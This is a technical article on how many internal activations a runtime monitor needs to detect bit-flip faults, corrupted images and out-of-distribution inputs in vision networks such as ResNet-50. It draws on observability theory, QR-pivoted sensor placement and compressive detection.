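# How many internal signals a monitor needs to detect anomalies in a deep vision network

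## What a monitor reads inside a vision network

A deep vision network is a program that takes an image and returns a prediction about it, such as the name of the main object or a box around every car. Where a wrong prediction could hurt someone, engineers often add a runtime monitor, which is smaller software or hardware that runs beside the network and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), European aviation guidance separates three things a monitor can watch: the input, the output, and the network's internal representation of the scene. The internal representation gives a monitor by far the most to read. A network of ordinary size computes millions of numbers for one image, and reading them takes time, so it is useful to know how few a monitor needs.

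A classifier's output can be misleading, although monitoring only the output would take less computation. The last step is usually softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one and look like probabilities. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifiers labelled about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a probability above 0.95.

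### From pixels to activations

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a sequence of layers, which in classic vision networks are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the results change from image to image. A large result means the patch under the filter resembles the pattern the filter responds to, perhaps an edge in an early layer or part of a wheel in a later one. A function called ReLU often then replaces negative results with zero.

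Each number produced this way is an activation, the output of one unit for one image. The activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it outputs many feature maps, each in its own channel. In a standard convolution, every filter in the next layer takes input from all of these channels. An abnormal value in one channel can therefore spread to every channel of the next layer, so a monitor may detect it without reading the channel where it arose.

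ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gives an idea of the scale. Its first group of blocks ends in an output of 256 channels, each 56 by 56 (*Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding*, 2018). One feature map therefore holds 3,136 activations, and the whole layer, called the example layer here, holds 802,816. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2020) gives a total of 11.1 million outputs for all the convolutional layers of ResNet-50. Adding up the 53 layers of the common PyTorch version gives the same figure (11,113,984). The example layer accounts for about 7% of the total. No convolutional layer is larger, and the smallest have 25,088 activations.

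Few monitors keep the raw activations. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, add up each feature map, which turns the example layer into 256 channel sums. They then take eleven quantiles of those sums, from the smallest to the largest in steps of 10%. Each quantile is a marker, one summary number for the layer. The monitor compares the markers with the lowest and highest values they reached on fault-free images, and a detector, here a decision tree, makes a decision based on the comparison. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, use eight numbers. Two describe the input image, three describe activations in two inner layers (a mean, a share of zeros and a maximum), and three describe the output.

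### What can go wrong

A memory fault is a flipped bit in the hardware that holds the network's weights or activations. The harm depends mostly on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. The number 0.5 is 2 to the power −1, and because the format adds 127 to every exponent, its exponent field contains 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of that field changes it to 254, which makes the number 2 to the power 127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by only about 0.00000006.

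Most bit flips are harmless. In experiments by Geissler and colleagues, random single flips changed the prediction in only about 1–3% of cases. They call a changed prediction with no error message silent data corruption (SDC). Sateesan and Dushku flipped random weight bits in a small classifier with 84% accuracy. Ten flips lowered its accuracy by 72.7 percentage points in one run, while 200 flips in another run did not lower it at all. When they stored the weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which have no exponent, even 500 flips made a negligible difference. The number of flips alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and results for 32-bit floating point may not apply to networks with integer weights.

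A flipped weight also stays flipped until someone reloads the network, whereas a flipped activation disappears with the next image. A monitor therefore has several chances to detect a weight fault, but only one to detect an isolated odd image. In the same 32-bit tests, the harmful fault that was hardest to detect triggered a flag on 66.5% of images. If the monitor raises an alarm after two flags in three consecutive images, Sateesan and Dushku calculate at least a 99% chance of catching that fault within twelve images.

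With corrupted images, the hardware works but the input is bad because of sensor noise, blur, fog or poor contrast. Geissler and colleagues observed that a memory fault typically changes a few activations by a large amount, while a corrupted image changes many activations slightly. It is also hard to say where corruption begins. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs already differed from the training data, but the classifier still got about four in five right.

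An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the network learned from. The clearest case is a new kind of object. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs, so any label it returns for those pixels is wrong. Many papers also count corrupted images as OOD, which makes their results hard to compare with tests on new objects.

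The remaining case is ordinary misclassification, where the hardware works and the image is unremarkable but the network's answer is wrong. Even a perfect OOD detector does not cover this case. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by using the known labels of their test sets, and counted how many of the network's errors it would have stopped. When the OOD inputs were new kinds of object, the median was below 93% of errors. The detector did worse with corrupted images and with images altered to fool the network.

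Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that an abnormal activation may come from a strange image or from the network misreading a normal one, and that the activation alone is not enough to tell which. They would therefore test every internal monitor on whether it catches wrong predictions. Their argument has some merit, though most of the published evidence uses out-of-distribution (OOD) labels. Because activations depend on the network as well as the image, a monitor that reads them can also detect a flipped weight, which a check on the image alone cannot.

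A monitor that detects one kind of anomaly well may miss another. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor, which uses eight numbers, flagged on average 88.1% of the images that passed through a harmfully corrupted 32-bit network. With the same eight numbers, it flagged 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which were OOD for that network. In both cases, it falsely flagged about 1% of normal images.

### Three aims

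Raising an alarm is a monitor's simplest task, since it only requires one number to leave its usual range. If an activation in the example layer jumps to 10^38, it dominates its channel sum, and that sum becomes the largest of the 256. The top quantile then reveals the fault, but it doesn't show which activation jumped or why.

Predicting whether the output is wrong is harder, because abnormal activity is often harmless and many errors occur while internal activity looks normal. As Cheng and colleagues stress, there is no correct answer to compare with during operation, so the monitor has to infer errors indirectly. For weight faults, an alarm may be nearly as good as an error prediction. Eight of the 18 corrupted 32-bit networks that Sateesan and Dushku tested had kept their accuracy, and the monitor flagged their images no more often than those of a healthy network. There is no reason to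 expect the same for ordinary misclassifications.

The most demanding aim is to recover the whole internal state, all 11 million activations, from the few that the monitor measures. Control theorists study this problem in general and call a unit whose value is measured directly an observation node. A channel sum is nearly useless for recovery because it gives one equation for 3,136 unknowns, so countless different feature maps share the same sum. Signals that are too few for recovery can still be enough for an alarm, so a lower bound on the number needed for recovery does not apply to alarms. Even full recovery would not show whether the prediction is right, since the activations do not include the true label.

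### Four ways to count

Papers on monitors often report a reduction ratio, which is the size of the full set divided by the size of the monitored set. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. For example, the full ResNet-50 monitor of Geissler and colleagues takes eleven markers from each of 53 layers, 583 in all. The reduced monitor keeps, on average, three markers from three layers (for some other networks two markers are enough).

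| What one counts | Full monitor | Reduced monitor | Reduction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers tapped | 53 | 3 | about 18 |
| Markers kept | 583 | 3 | about 194 |
| Activation values read | about 11.1 million | 75,264 to 2,408,448 | about 148 down to 4.6 |

The last row, calculated from the layer sizes of ResNet-50, is a range because the result depends on which three layers remain. Three of the smallest layers hold a total of 75,264 activations, while three the size of the example layer hold 2.4 million. In the second case, a monitor that keeps one marker in 194 still reads more than a fifth of all the activations.

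Computing a marker requires reading many activations, even though the result takes little memory to store. A channel sum is one number, but computing it means reading all 3,136 activations in the feature map. A quantile of the channel sums needs every sum in the layer, so computing one marker from the example layer takes 802,816 readings. The other ten markers from that layer then require no further readings. The maximum that Sateesan and Dushku track also requires reading every activation in the layer, although their circuit design saves memory by storing only the largest value so far.

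Time is the fourth thing to count, and it can't be calculated from the other three. It often depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. Radosavovic and colleagues found that on graphics processors, the number of activations can track running time more closely than the number of arithmetic steps does, because these chips spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion multiply-and-add steps for an image, so summing all 11.1 million activations would add less than 0.3% to the arithmetic. But a monitor that has to fetch the activations again may take far longer than expected from the number of additions, and one that sums them while they are still on the chip may take less time.

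The usual measure is overhead, the extra inference time the monitor adds as a percentage of inference time without it. Published figures start at 0.3%. Reported timings can exclude part of the monitor's computation. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor takes two clock cycles to decide, but that count excludes the time needed to compute the eight numbers, which a separate processor does first in their prototype.

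### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a test set has 100 normal images and 20 anomalous ones, and the monitor raises 25 alarms, 15 of them on anomalies. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall, the share of anomalies that trigger an alarm, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of normal images that trigger an alarm, is 10 out of 100, or 10%.

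Precision depends on how common anomalies are. If the same monitor had to find the same 20 anomalies among 10,000 normal images, recall would still be 75%, but there would be about 1,000 false alarms and precision would drop to 1.5%. This matters for fault-injection experiments, in which researchers corrupt inputs, weights or activations on purpose. The ratio of faulty to fault-free cases was about two to one in the data of Geissler and colleagues, whereas almost every image in a working car is fault-free.

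Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The test set above has 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, and if the anomaly scores higher in 1,800 of them, the AUROC is 90%. Random guessing gives 50%.

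FPR95 is the share of normal images a monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. If the threshold that catches 19 of the 20 anomalies also flags 30 of the 100 normal images, FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. Some OOD papers use the same name for a different quantity. They treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of normal inputs.

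A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be unusable in practice. One of Sateesan and Dushku's eight numbers, the entropy of the output (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes), separated normal images from house numbers with an AUROC of 83.6%. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce a false alarm every ten seconds, on average, in a driving system that processes ten images a second.

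## What theory says about recovering the full internal state

Recovering the full internal state is the hardest of the three aims and has the most exact theory. Control theorists ask how many of a network's nodes (units) they must measure to work out the values of all the others. Two papers from 2026 answer this for networks that use ReLU or a closely related function, and the answers range from one node to all of them. Both papers study recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs and apply the same weights at every step. An ordinary vision network does neither, so the theorems need some adapting before they apply to it.

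### Observability

The state of a recurrent network is the list of values that its n nodes have at one moment. The network is observable from a set of nodes if measuring those nodes over a fixed number of steps gives different sequences for any two different starting states. If two starting states give the same sequence, no computation on the measurements can distinguish them.

In a ring of n nodes where every value moves one place along at each step, measuring a single node for n steps reveals all n starting values, so one observation node is enough. This changes if each value passes through a ReLU as it moves. In a ring of two nodes, the starting states (4, −3) and (4, −5) then both produce the sequence 4, 0, 4, 0 at the first node, because the ReLU turns both −3 and −5 into zero before they reach it. Only a measurement of the second node at the very start could distinguish the two states.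 The same is true for every node, so a ring of any size needs all n nodes to be observed.

If the starting values are never negative, ReLU does not change them, and one node is enough again. Sun, Ching and Akutsu (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks*, that a ReLU network behaves like a linear one when its starting values, weights and biases are all non-negative, and that one observation node is then enough in the best case.

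### ReLU networks need at least half

Sun and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with n nodes needs at least n/2 observation nodes if its starting values can be any real numbers. Adding connections or measuring for longer does not lower this minimum.

To prove this, we assume that fewer than half of the n nodes are measured. We hold the measured starting values fixed and move the unmeasured ones along a line that changes the weighted sum at every node that depends on them. Each of these sums has one sign far enough along the line and the other sign far enough in the opposite direction, so at one of the two ends at most n/2 of them are positive. Only the nodes with positive sums pass on any information about the unmeasured values. That gives at most n/2 equations for more than n/2 unknowns, so some small change in the unmeasured values leaves the positive sums unchanged and the negative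 sums negative. The states before and after this change have the same measured values at the start and become identical one step later.

The proof may need very large starting values, which may not occur in practice. Sun and colleagues limited the values to between −50 and 50 in random networks of 10 to 14 nodes. For every set they tried with fewer than half the nodes, they found two starting states whose measurements stayed within 0.01 of each other for 40 steps.

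Some networks do get by with exactly half. In one of the paper's examples, four nodes update as follows:

- node 1 becomes max(x₁ + x₂, 0)
- node 2 becomes max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)
- node 3 becomes max(x₁ − x₂, 0)
- node 4 becomes max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

Nodes 3 and 4 are the observation nodes. If x₁ starts at 5 and x₂ at −2, node 3 minus node 4 is 7 after one step, which is x₁ − x₂. After two steps the difference is 3, which is x₁ + x₂. Half the sum of 7 and 3 gives x₁ = 5, and subtracting 7 from that gives x₂ = −2. This works because the network computes each quantity together with its negative, so one of the two always passes through ReLU unchanged.

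*On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks* (Sun, Ching and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ReLU network whose weights are all positive always needs all n, for the same reason as the ring.

### Leaky-ReLU networks range from one node to nearly all

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant, such as 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero. Then −3 becomes −0.3 and −5 becomes −0.5, and the original value is easy to recover. Sun and colleagues prove that for any such network, the number of observation nodes needed is at most

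N + ⌊(K − 1)(n − N) / K⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. As before, n is the number of nodes. K is the maximum indegree, the largest number of nodes that feed directly into any one node. N is the number of top strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a group of nodes, as large as possible, in which connections lead from every node to every other (a single node can form one). It is a top component if no connection leads out of it, which means that its values never reach the rest of the network and it needs an observation node of its own.

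The rest of the formula comes from calculating some inputs instead of measuring them. If a node's values over time are available, undoing the leaky ReLU gives the weighted sum of its K inputs. Someone who measures K − 1 of those inputs can subtract their weighted values from the sum to calculate the last. In the worst case, every K nodes require K − 1 measurements.

In the paper's seven-node example, nodes 2 and 3 feed node 1, nodes 4 and 5 feed node 2, and nodes 6 and 7 feed node 4. K is 2, and N is 1 because only node 1 has no outgoing connection. The formula gives 1 + 6/2 = 4, and monitoring nodes 1, 2, 4 and 6 is enough. Node 1's second value gives the weighted sum of the starting values of nodes 2 and 3, and subtracting node 2's contribution leaves node 3's. The same method recovers the starting values of nodes 5 and 7.

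With more connections per node, the bound approaches the total number of nodes. For n = 1000, K = 100 and N = 1, it is 1 + ⌊98,901/100⌋ = 990 nodes. Convolutional layers often have an even higher indegree. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, and at K = 576 the bound is close to 99.8% of the nodes.

Some networks need that many observation nodes, so no better bound holds for every network. But this is the worst case, and Sun and colleagues also construct networks that need only one. In one of these, node 1 depends only on node 2, and each later node depends on its neighbours. The second value of node 1 gives the starting value of node 2, its third value gives that of node 3, and so on for n steps. Such networks are probably rare. In their exhaustive search of small random networks, all needed at least two observation nodes, though far fewer than the worst case.

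A layered network is closer in structure to a vision network. Sun and colleagues state that when every layer has L nodes, the minimum number of nodes to measure is L, the width of one layer. Counting the measurements makes this plausible for a simple stack of D layers. There are D × L starting values to recover, and all of them have left the stack after D steps, so each node can supply at most D useful measurements and at least L nodes are needed. Measuring the whole last layer is enough if the weights between neighbouring layers form invertible matrices.

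### From recurrent networks to vision networks

In these theorems, an observation node provides a new measurement at every step. A feed-forward vision network passes each image once through layers with different weights, so each unit provides only one number per image. The single-node results therefore do not apply to such a network, and the 50% and 99% figures are not requirements for a vision monitor.

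A more basic difference is that the theorems allow any starting state, whereas the activations of a vision network all follow from the image and the weights. A monitor that holds both can recompute all 11 million activations of ResNet-50 without measuring any. This requires a second inference, which takes another 4.1 billion multiply-and-add steps and adds about 100% overhead if the two runs follow one another on the same hardware. Recovering the state from measurements is therefore reasonable only if it takes no more computation than the second inference.

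The recomputed activations are those of a run without hardware faults, so they may differ from what the hardware held during the first run. If a bit flips in an activation during the first run and the second run is clean, comparing the two outputs reveals any changed prediction. If the flip is in a weight, a second run with the same damaged weights repeats the error, so the monitor needs a clean copy of the weights. For a strange image or an ordinary misclassification, the second run only reproduces the same activations.

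A monitor without the image has to work backwards from the activations it reads, and ReLU makes this harder because it can give different inputs the same output. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a ReLU layer can keep all real-valued inputs distinct only if it has at least twice as many outputs as inputs. Reversing an input's sign switches off the units that were active, so the layer needs enough units for both an input and its negative. Layers with random weights need even more outputs. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) proves that wide layers with independent Gaussian weights and no biases have a sharp threshold between 4 and 7 outputs per input, and numerical estimates put it near 6.698. Below the threshold, some pairs of inputs almost certainly produce the same output.

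These results also overstate the difficulty for inner layers, whose inputs are usually nonnegative because they have already passed through ReLU. As Puthawala and colleagues point out, a layer that copies positive inputs loses no information, even with only one output per input. Narrow layers are a more serious obstacle. The smallest convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have 25,088 activations, a sixth of the 150,528 numbers in the image, so the activations of one such layer cannot determine an arbitrary image. But real photographs are much more regular than arbitrary images, which may allow a monitor to recover ordinary states from few readings.

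### Choosing sensors by QR pivoting

Engineers who measure ocean temperatures or air flow also have to infer a large state from a few sensors. *Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction* (Manohar, Brunton and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that the states of many systems lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so every state of such a system is roughly a weighted sum of the same r patterns. Someone who knows the patterns only has to find the r weights, and r well-chosen point measurements give r equations for them.

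The difficulty is in choosing the points. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick 10 activations out of 1,000, so nobody can try them all. The method of Manohar and colleagues makes one choice at a time:

1. Record the state for many normal inputs, and use the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix computation, to find the r patterns that reproduce the recordings best.
2. Give each activation a row of r numbers, its value in each pattern.
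3. Choose the activation with the longest row.
4. Subtract from every other row the part that is parallel to the chosen row, and choose the longest remaining row. Repeat until there are r sensors.

Mathematicians call this procedure QR factorisation with column pivoting. Subtracting the parallel part prevents the method from choosing two sensors that measure nearly the same thing.

Here is a made-up layer with four activations and two patterns (in practice the patterns have length one and are at right angles, but whole numbers are easier to follow):

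| Activation | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Squared length | Squared length after the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 16 | chosen |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Activation 1 has the longest row, so it becomes the first sensor. Its row points along pattern 1, so subtracting from every other row the part parallel to it sets their pattern 1 entries to zero. Activation 2 had the second-longest row, but most of that row was parallel to activation 1's, so activation 3 now has the longest row and becomes the second sensor.

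If the sensors read 8 and 6, the weight of pattern 1 is 8/4 = 2 and the weight of pattern 2 is 6/2 = 3. Activation 2 must be 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 9, and activation 4 must be 2 + 3 = 5. Placing the sensors at activations 1 and 3 also limits the effect of noise. An error of 0.1 at activation 3 changes the estimate of activation 2 by only 0.05, whereas with sensors at activations 1 and 2, an error of 0.1 at activation 2 would change the estimate of activation 3 by 0.2.

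The savings can be very large. For a simulated flow around a cylinder, Manohar and colleagues needed 42 sensors for about 90,000 grid points, a reduction ratio of about 2,100. This is an ideal case, because the flow repeats itself regularly. For face photographs of 1,024 pixels, their cut-off keeps 166 patterns, so the ratio falls to about 6. Williams, Zahn and Kutz (2022), in *Data-driven sensor placement with shallow decoder networks*, add that random positions work as well as carefully chosen ones when there are plenty of sensors, but careful placement helps when there are few. They also replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, which rebuilt the state more accurately from the same sensors.

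Rebuilding the state also takes computation, about r multiply-and-add steps per activation with r sensors. For the example layer of 802,816 activations, 42 sensors would require 34 million steps, less than 1% of the arithmetic in ResNet-50. With about 5,100 sensors, rebuilding this one layer would take as many steps as running the whole network.

### Why anomalies come out worst

The method assumes that the internal state is a mixture of patterns from normal data. Many anomalies break that assumption, and these are the cases where accurate recovery matters most for a monitor.

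If a bit flip in the small example raises activation 2 from 9 to 1,000, the sensors at activations 1 and 3 still read 8 and 6, so the reconstruction still gives 9 for activation 2 and the state looks normal. If the flip raises activation 1 to 1,000 instead, the reconstruction spreads the error to activations 2 and 4, which come out as 753 and 253 although neither has changed. A range check on the first sensor would catch this fault, but the reconstruction adds nothing to that check, because two equations with two unknowns always have an exact solution here and so never produce a mismatch.

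An additional sensor allows a consistency check. In normal states, activation 4 equals a quarter of activation 1 plus half of activation 3, so a monitor that reads all three can raise an alarm when the equation doesn't hold. Manohar and colleagues also extend their method to more sensors than patterns, but to reduce the effect of noise. Even with the additional sensor, a fault confined to activation 2 goes undetected within this layer. The monitor would have to detect it in a later layer, after the abnormal value has spread.

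Anomalies that stay within the subspace are easier to detect. For example, an unusually bright image might multiply the weights of familiar patterns by five. The reconstruction would still be accurate, and the sensor readings would look extreme. The method is weakest when an image produces a combination of activations absent from the normal data. Manohar and colleagues recommend their tailored sensors only when the type of signal is known in advance. For unknown signals, they suggest compressed sensing, which often uses random projections and needs more measurements.

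### Pivoted QR inside neural networks

Researchers have already applied pivoted QR to network activations, mainly to make networks smaller. Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, ran sample images through a network and used pivoted QR to choose which channels to keep. They approximated each removed channel as a weighted sum of the kept ones and built these sums into the next layer's weights. They halved the arithmetic in VGG-16, an older image classifier, and retrained it briefly. On small test photographs, the compressed network gave the same answer as the original 97.3% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a separately trained copy of the full network.

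Much of the information in the removed channels was therefore available from the others. For a monitor, though, the reduction in signals is modest. A layer's arithmetic grows with its input channels times its output channels, so if every layer kept the same share of its channels, halving the arithmetic would leave about 71% of them. That is a reduction ratio of 1.4, and each remaining channel is still a whole feature map. Other networks can be reduced further. The same method removed 95% of the arithmetic from a network that predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins, with no significant loss of accuracy.

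In one experiment, Chee and colleagues left one of the ten classes out of the images used to choose channels, then halved the network's arithmetic without retraining. Accuracy on the missing class fell by only a few percentage points, so channels chosen for nine classes carried most of the information needed for the tenth. This is encouraging for cases where the calibration images have a gap, but the original network had learned all ten classes, so the result is much weaker evidence about new kinds of object or flipped bits.

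Two other papers use the idea with the same aim. *Efficient Inference of CNNs via Channel Pruning* (2019) describes a similar selection of channels in convolutional networks, and *STAT* (2024) extends the approach to transformers, a newer type of network. The method in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) is closer to a monitor, but it uses no point sensors. It compresses a layer's input into a few weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much as possible of the effect of the layer's weights. Each sum can draw on every input value, so the method keeps fewer numbers but may still need to read as many values as before.

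## What theory says about detecting a change

Detecting a signal usually takes far fewer measurements than reconstructing it. In *Sparse Signal Detection from Incoherent Projections*, Duarte, Davenport and colleagues (2006) simulated a weak signal of 1,024 values under strong interference and measured random weighted sums of those values. About 50 sums were enough to detect the signal reliably, while reconstructing it accurately took about 150.

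Arias-Castro (2011), in *Detecting a Vector Based on Linear Measurements*, points out that one measurement may be enough to detect a sufficiently large change, but identifying which S values changed takes at least S measurements, however large the change is.

### A known change in Gaussian noise

Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues (2010), in *Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements*, worked out how detection improves with the number of measurements. In their problem, a normal input produces N values of independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An anomaly adds a known pattern s, a list of N shifts, one for each value.

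Suppose first that the detector reads all N values. The best score is the sum of each value times its expected shift. On normal inputs, this score has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of s (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts). The anomaly raises the mean to ‖s‖², which is ‖s‖/σ standard deviations above zero. Squaring this gives the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖s‖²/σ².

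The detector's threshold is Q⁻¹(α) standard deviations above the mean score without an anomaly, where α is the false alarm rate the designer accepts. Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and Q⁻¹(α) is the value it exceeds with probability α. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is Q⁻¹(0.01) = 2.33 standard deviations above that mean. An anomaly raises the score by √SNR standard deviations, so the detector catches it with probability Q(Q⁻¹(α) − √SNR).

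Now suppose the detector has only M random projections. A random projection is a weighted sum of all N values with random weights. The M lists of weights have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the noise in each sum still has standard deviation σ. A full set of N such sums would capture the whole squared length of s, and M of them capture a share of M/N on average. The detector knows the weights, so it can calculate the pattern that s produces in the M sums and compute the score from that. The only change is that ‖s‖ shrinks to about √(M/N) ‖s‖, which gives

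detection probability ≈ Q(Q⁻¹(α) − √(M/N) · √SNR)

The approximation is good when M is large. In *Detection and Estimation with Compressive Measurements*, Davenport, Wakin and Baraniuk (2006) drew 100 random sets of weights with N = 10,000 and M = 500. Even the best and worst sets performed close to what the formula predicts.

With an SNR of 100 and M equal to a tenth of N, the anomaly raises the score by √0.1 × 10 = 3.16 standard deviations. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 2.33, so the detection probability is Q(−0.84), or 80%. The table shows results for other numbers of measurements and for weaker anomalies, all at the same false alarm rate.

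| Size of the anomaly | SNR | M = 1% of N | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 9% | 46% | 80% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| Half | 25 | 3% | 11% | 23% | 57% | 99.6% |
| A fifth | 4 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% | 37% |

Detection depends only on the SNR multiplied by M/N, the ratio of measurements to values. Halving an anomaly's size quarters its SNR, so detecting it equally well takes four times as many measurements. Catching 99% of anomalies requires a product of about 21.6, which takes 22% as many measurements as values at an SNR of 100 and 87% at an SNR of 25. If the SNR is below 21.6, even N measurements are too few to catch 99%.

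A stricter false alarm rate also requires more measurements. At ten images a second, one false alarm per million images works out to slightly less than one a day. With the threshold set for that rate and an SNR of 100, detection falls from 80% to 6% when M is 10% of N, and from 99.6% to 60% when M is 25% of N.

If the designers know the pattern s in advance, a single sum weighted in proportion to s detects it as well as all N values do, and better than random projections. Random projections are useful when the pattern becomes known only after the system is built, because the same projections work for almost any pattern. *Application of Compressive Sensing Techniques in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Wimalajeewa and Varshney, 2017) reports that measurements designed for a detection task outperform random ones but take more computation.

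### Assumptions that activations break

Even with random projections, the detector needs s to compute the score. A monitor in a vision network usually has to detect anomalies that nobody has described, so s is usually unknown. The monitor can instead sum the squares of all its measurements, since almost any change makes the total larger.

Summing the squared activations without knowing the anomaly's pattern is far less sensitive. In the example layer of 802,816 activations, the sum of squares on normal inputs has a standard deviation of 1,267 (in units of σ²), and an anomaly with an SNR of 100 adds only 100 to the sum. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector would catch about 1.2% of such anomalies after reading the entire layer, whereas a detector that knew the pattern would catch nearly all of them. For a detector to catch 99% of anomalies without knowing their pattern, the anomalies would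 have to be more than 16 times as large as with a known pattern.

Activations are also not independent. Suppose an anomaly raises every activation by 0.1σ. If the activations varied independently, averaging about 2,165 of them would detect the anomaly 99% of the time, regardless of the layer's size. But if every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because all activations rise a little in bright images, the average has a standard deviation of at least 0.1σ across normal images. Averaging all 802,816 activations would then detect the anomaly only 9% of the time. Correlation can also help, because it lets a monitor check whether activations are consistent with each other.

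Activations are also not Gaussian. After ReLU, many are exactly zero and a few are large, so a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations may not give a 1% false alarm rate. Designers can fix this by setting the threshold from recorded normal images, but the predicted detection rates remain unreliable. According to *Detection with Multimodal Dependent Data Using Low Dimensional Random Projections* (2016), the literature at the time had no proper comparison of full and compressed detection for data that are both non-Gaussian and dependent.

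The last difference is that the noise is the variation between normal images, which is present before the monitor measures anything. There is little measurement error to average out, because a fault-free network normally computes the same activations each time it processes the same image. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, show that with this kind of noise, random projections reduce the SNR by a factor of about N/M, because each projection mixes in the variation of all N values, including those the anomaly leaves unchanged. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) gives the loss as 3 decibels, or half the SNR, each time the number of measurements halves.

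The same anomaly can therefore have a different SNR in different applications. A camera above a conveyor belt records less normal variation than a camera on a car, so a monitor for the conveyor belt could work with fewer measurements.

### Random projections and random subsets

Like a channel sum, a random projection saves storage but still requires reading every activation. Each projection also takes N multiply-and-add steps. For the example layer, computing enough projections to equal 1% of the number of activations would take 6.4 billion steps, more than the 4.1 billion that ResNet-50 needs for the whole image. Structured weights greatly reduce the number of steps. *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing* (Candès and Plan, 2010) includes rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, among its examples of good measurements. A fast algorithm computes all the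 Hadamard sums for this layer in about 21 million additions, but it still has to read every activation.

Using a random subset of M activations reduces how many the monitor must read, but how well it detects an anomaly depends on how many activations the anomaly affects. An SNR of 100 could mean that one activation shifts by 10σ, or that all 802,816 shift by 0.011σ each. With random projections and a known pattern, the detection rate is 80% in both cases when M is 10% of N. A random 10% subset also detects the even shift 80% of the time, because it captures exactly a tenth of the squared length of s. For the shift in a single activation, its detection rate is only about 11%, including false alarms.

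A monitor that reads M of a network's N neurons misses a single-neuron spike with probability 1 − M/N, so a 10% subset misses 90% of spikes, even those as large as 10^38. Candès and Plan call reading single entries at random a "lousy acquisition protocol" for this reason. Recovering a signal with one nonzero entry among N takes about N log N random draws (with repeats), more than reading every entry once.

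Later layers make a spike easier to detect because they spread it across many activations. Some ResNet-50 layers apply 3 by 3 filters to 64 channels of 56 by 56 activations and output 64 channels of the same size. One abnormal input value falls under each filter at up to nine positions, so it can change 576 of the 200,704 outputs. A 1% subset has a 99% chance of missing the spike in the layer where it arises, but only a 0.3% chance of missing all 576 changed outputs. If ReLU sets half of those outputs to zero, the chance of missing the rest is still only about 6%.

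The spike also becomes weaker as it spreads. With 576 inputs, a typical weight of 1/24 roughly preserves the size of the activations. At that weight, a spike of 10σ changes each output by about 0.4σ and may no longer stand out, while a spike of 10^38 still produces values around 4 × 10^36. Reading a subset of a later layer is therefore a reasonable way to catch extreme values, but not moderate ones.

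A flipped weight is easier to catch than a flipped activation, even within a single image, because a flipped weight can change a whole feature map. A random sample of 0.1% of the example layer's activations has a 96% chance of including at least one of the 3,136 in that map.

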